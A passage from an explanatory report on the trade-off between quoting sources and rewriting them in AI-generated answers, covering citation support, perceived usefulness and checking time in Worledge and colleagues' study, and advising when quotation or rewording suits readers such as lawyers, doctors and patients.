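Rewriting made partial support more common, but the entailed answers were so much shorter that they had 115 sentences without full support in total, compared with 134 for the quoted answers and 145 for the paraphrased ones. A reader who wants fewer doubtful sentences in a whole answer might therefore prefer the entailed version.

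Thirty-one annotators rated the answers for usefulness and fluency, and the researchers timed them as they checked sentences against their citations. Checking a paraphrased sentence took over 40% longer than checking a quoted one. Checking also took longer at the more abstractive levels when the citations fully supported the sentence, so faulty citations don't explain all of the extra time. A reader can match a quotation to its source by sight, but has to compare meanings to check a paraphrase.

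Perceived usefulness rose with abstraction. Of the quoted answers rated below the top score for usefulness, 65% reached that score when paraphrased and 90% did in the entailed version. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave four facts about the films and directors without drawing a conclusion, while the entailed answer began with "No".

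Worledge and colleagues report that as answers become more abstractive, perceived usefulness rises by up to 200%, but the number of properly cited sentences falls by up to 50% and checking takes up to three times as long. These figures exaggerate the effect of rewriting, because the most abstractive system they compared was GPT-4 answering without sources, with separate software finding citations afterwards. Only 43.4% of its sentences were fully supported, and most of the rest had no citation. The 200% is also hard to interpret because it is the largest increase possible on the annotators' 1-to-3 scale.

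Usefulness ratings do not show whether an answer is correct. For a question about how the Episcopal Church is organized, the entailed answer is much easier for a child to read than the quotations, which include "bicameral" and "synodical". But it also contains the claim that members "work together to make sure everyone agrees", and the passage cited for that claim mentions only shared authority.

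### Choosing between quotation and rewriting

Quotation makes most sense when exact wording matters and a mistake could do serious harm, as with a contract term or the dose of a medicine. Worledge and colleagues recommend it for lawyers searching through documents and doctors reading patient histories, because these readers can understand the original wording and need to check it quickly. The quotation should include enough context to show how the source uses the words. One answer in their study quoted a statement about property rights in India as fact, but in the source it was a statement in a multiple-choice question.

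Light rewording suits readers who want a short, connected text and could recover from an occasional error, as with much everyday news. Names, numbers and conditions should stay as they are in the source. As a rough guide to the risk, the mild penalty on copying led BART to make about one extra error in 24 judged CNN/DM sentences. At that rate, rewording a sentence is worthwhile if the harm from an error would be less than 24 times the benefit of the better wording. The best current models probably make fewer errors when they reword, which would make rewording worthwhile in more cases.

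Free rewriting works well when errors matter little, as in brainstorming, or when readers could not use the original wording. The choice is hardest when readers need a rewritten text but an error could harm them, as with a medical record simplified for a patient. Worledge and colleagues recommend the paraphrased or entailed level in these cases, with an expert checking the result. They also suggest mixing levels within one text. A patient's summary could explain the diagnosis in plain language and quote the dosage instructions exactly.
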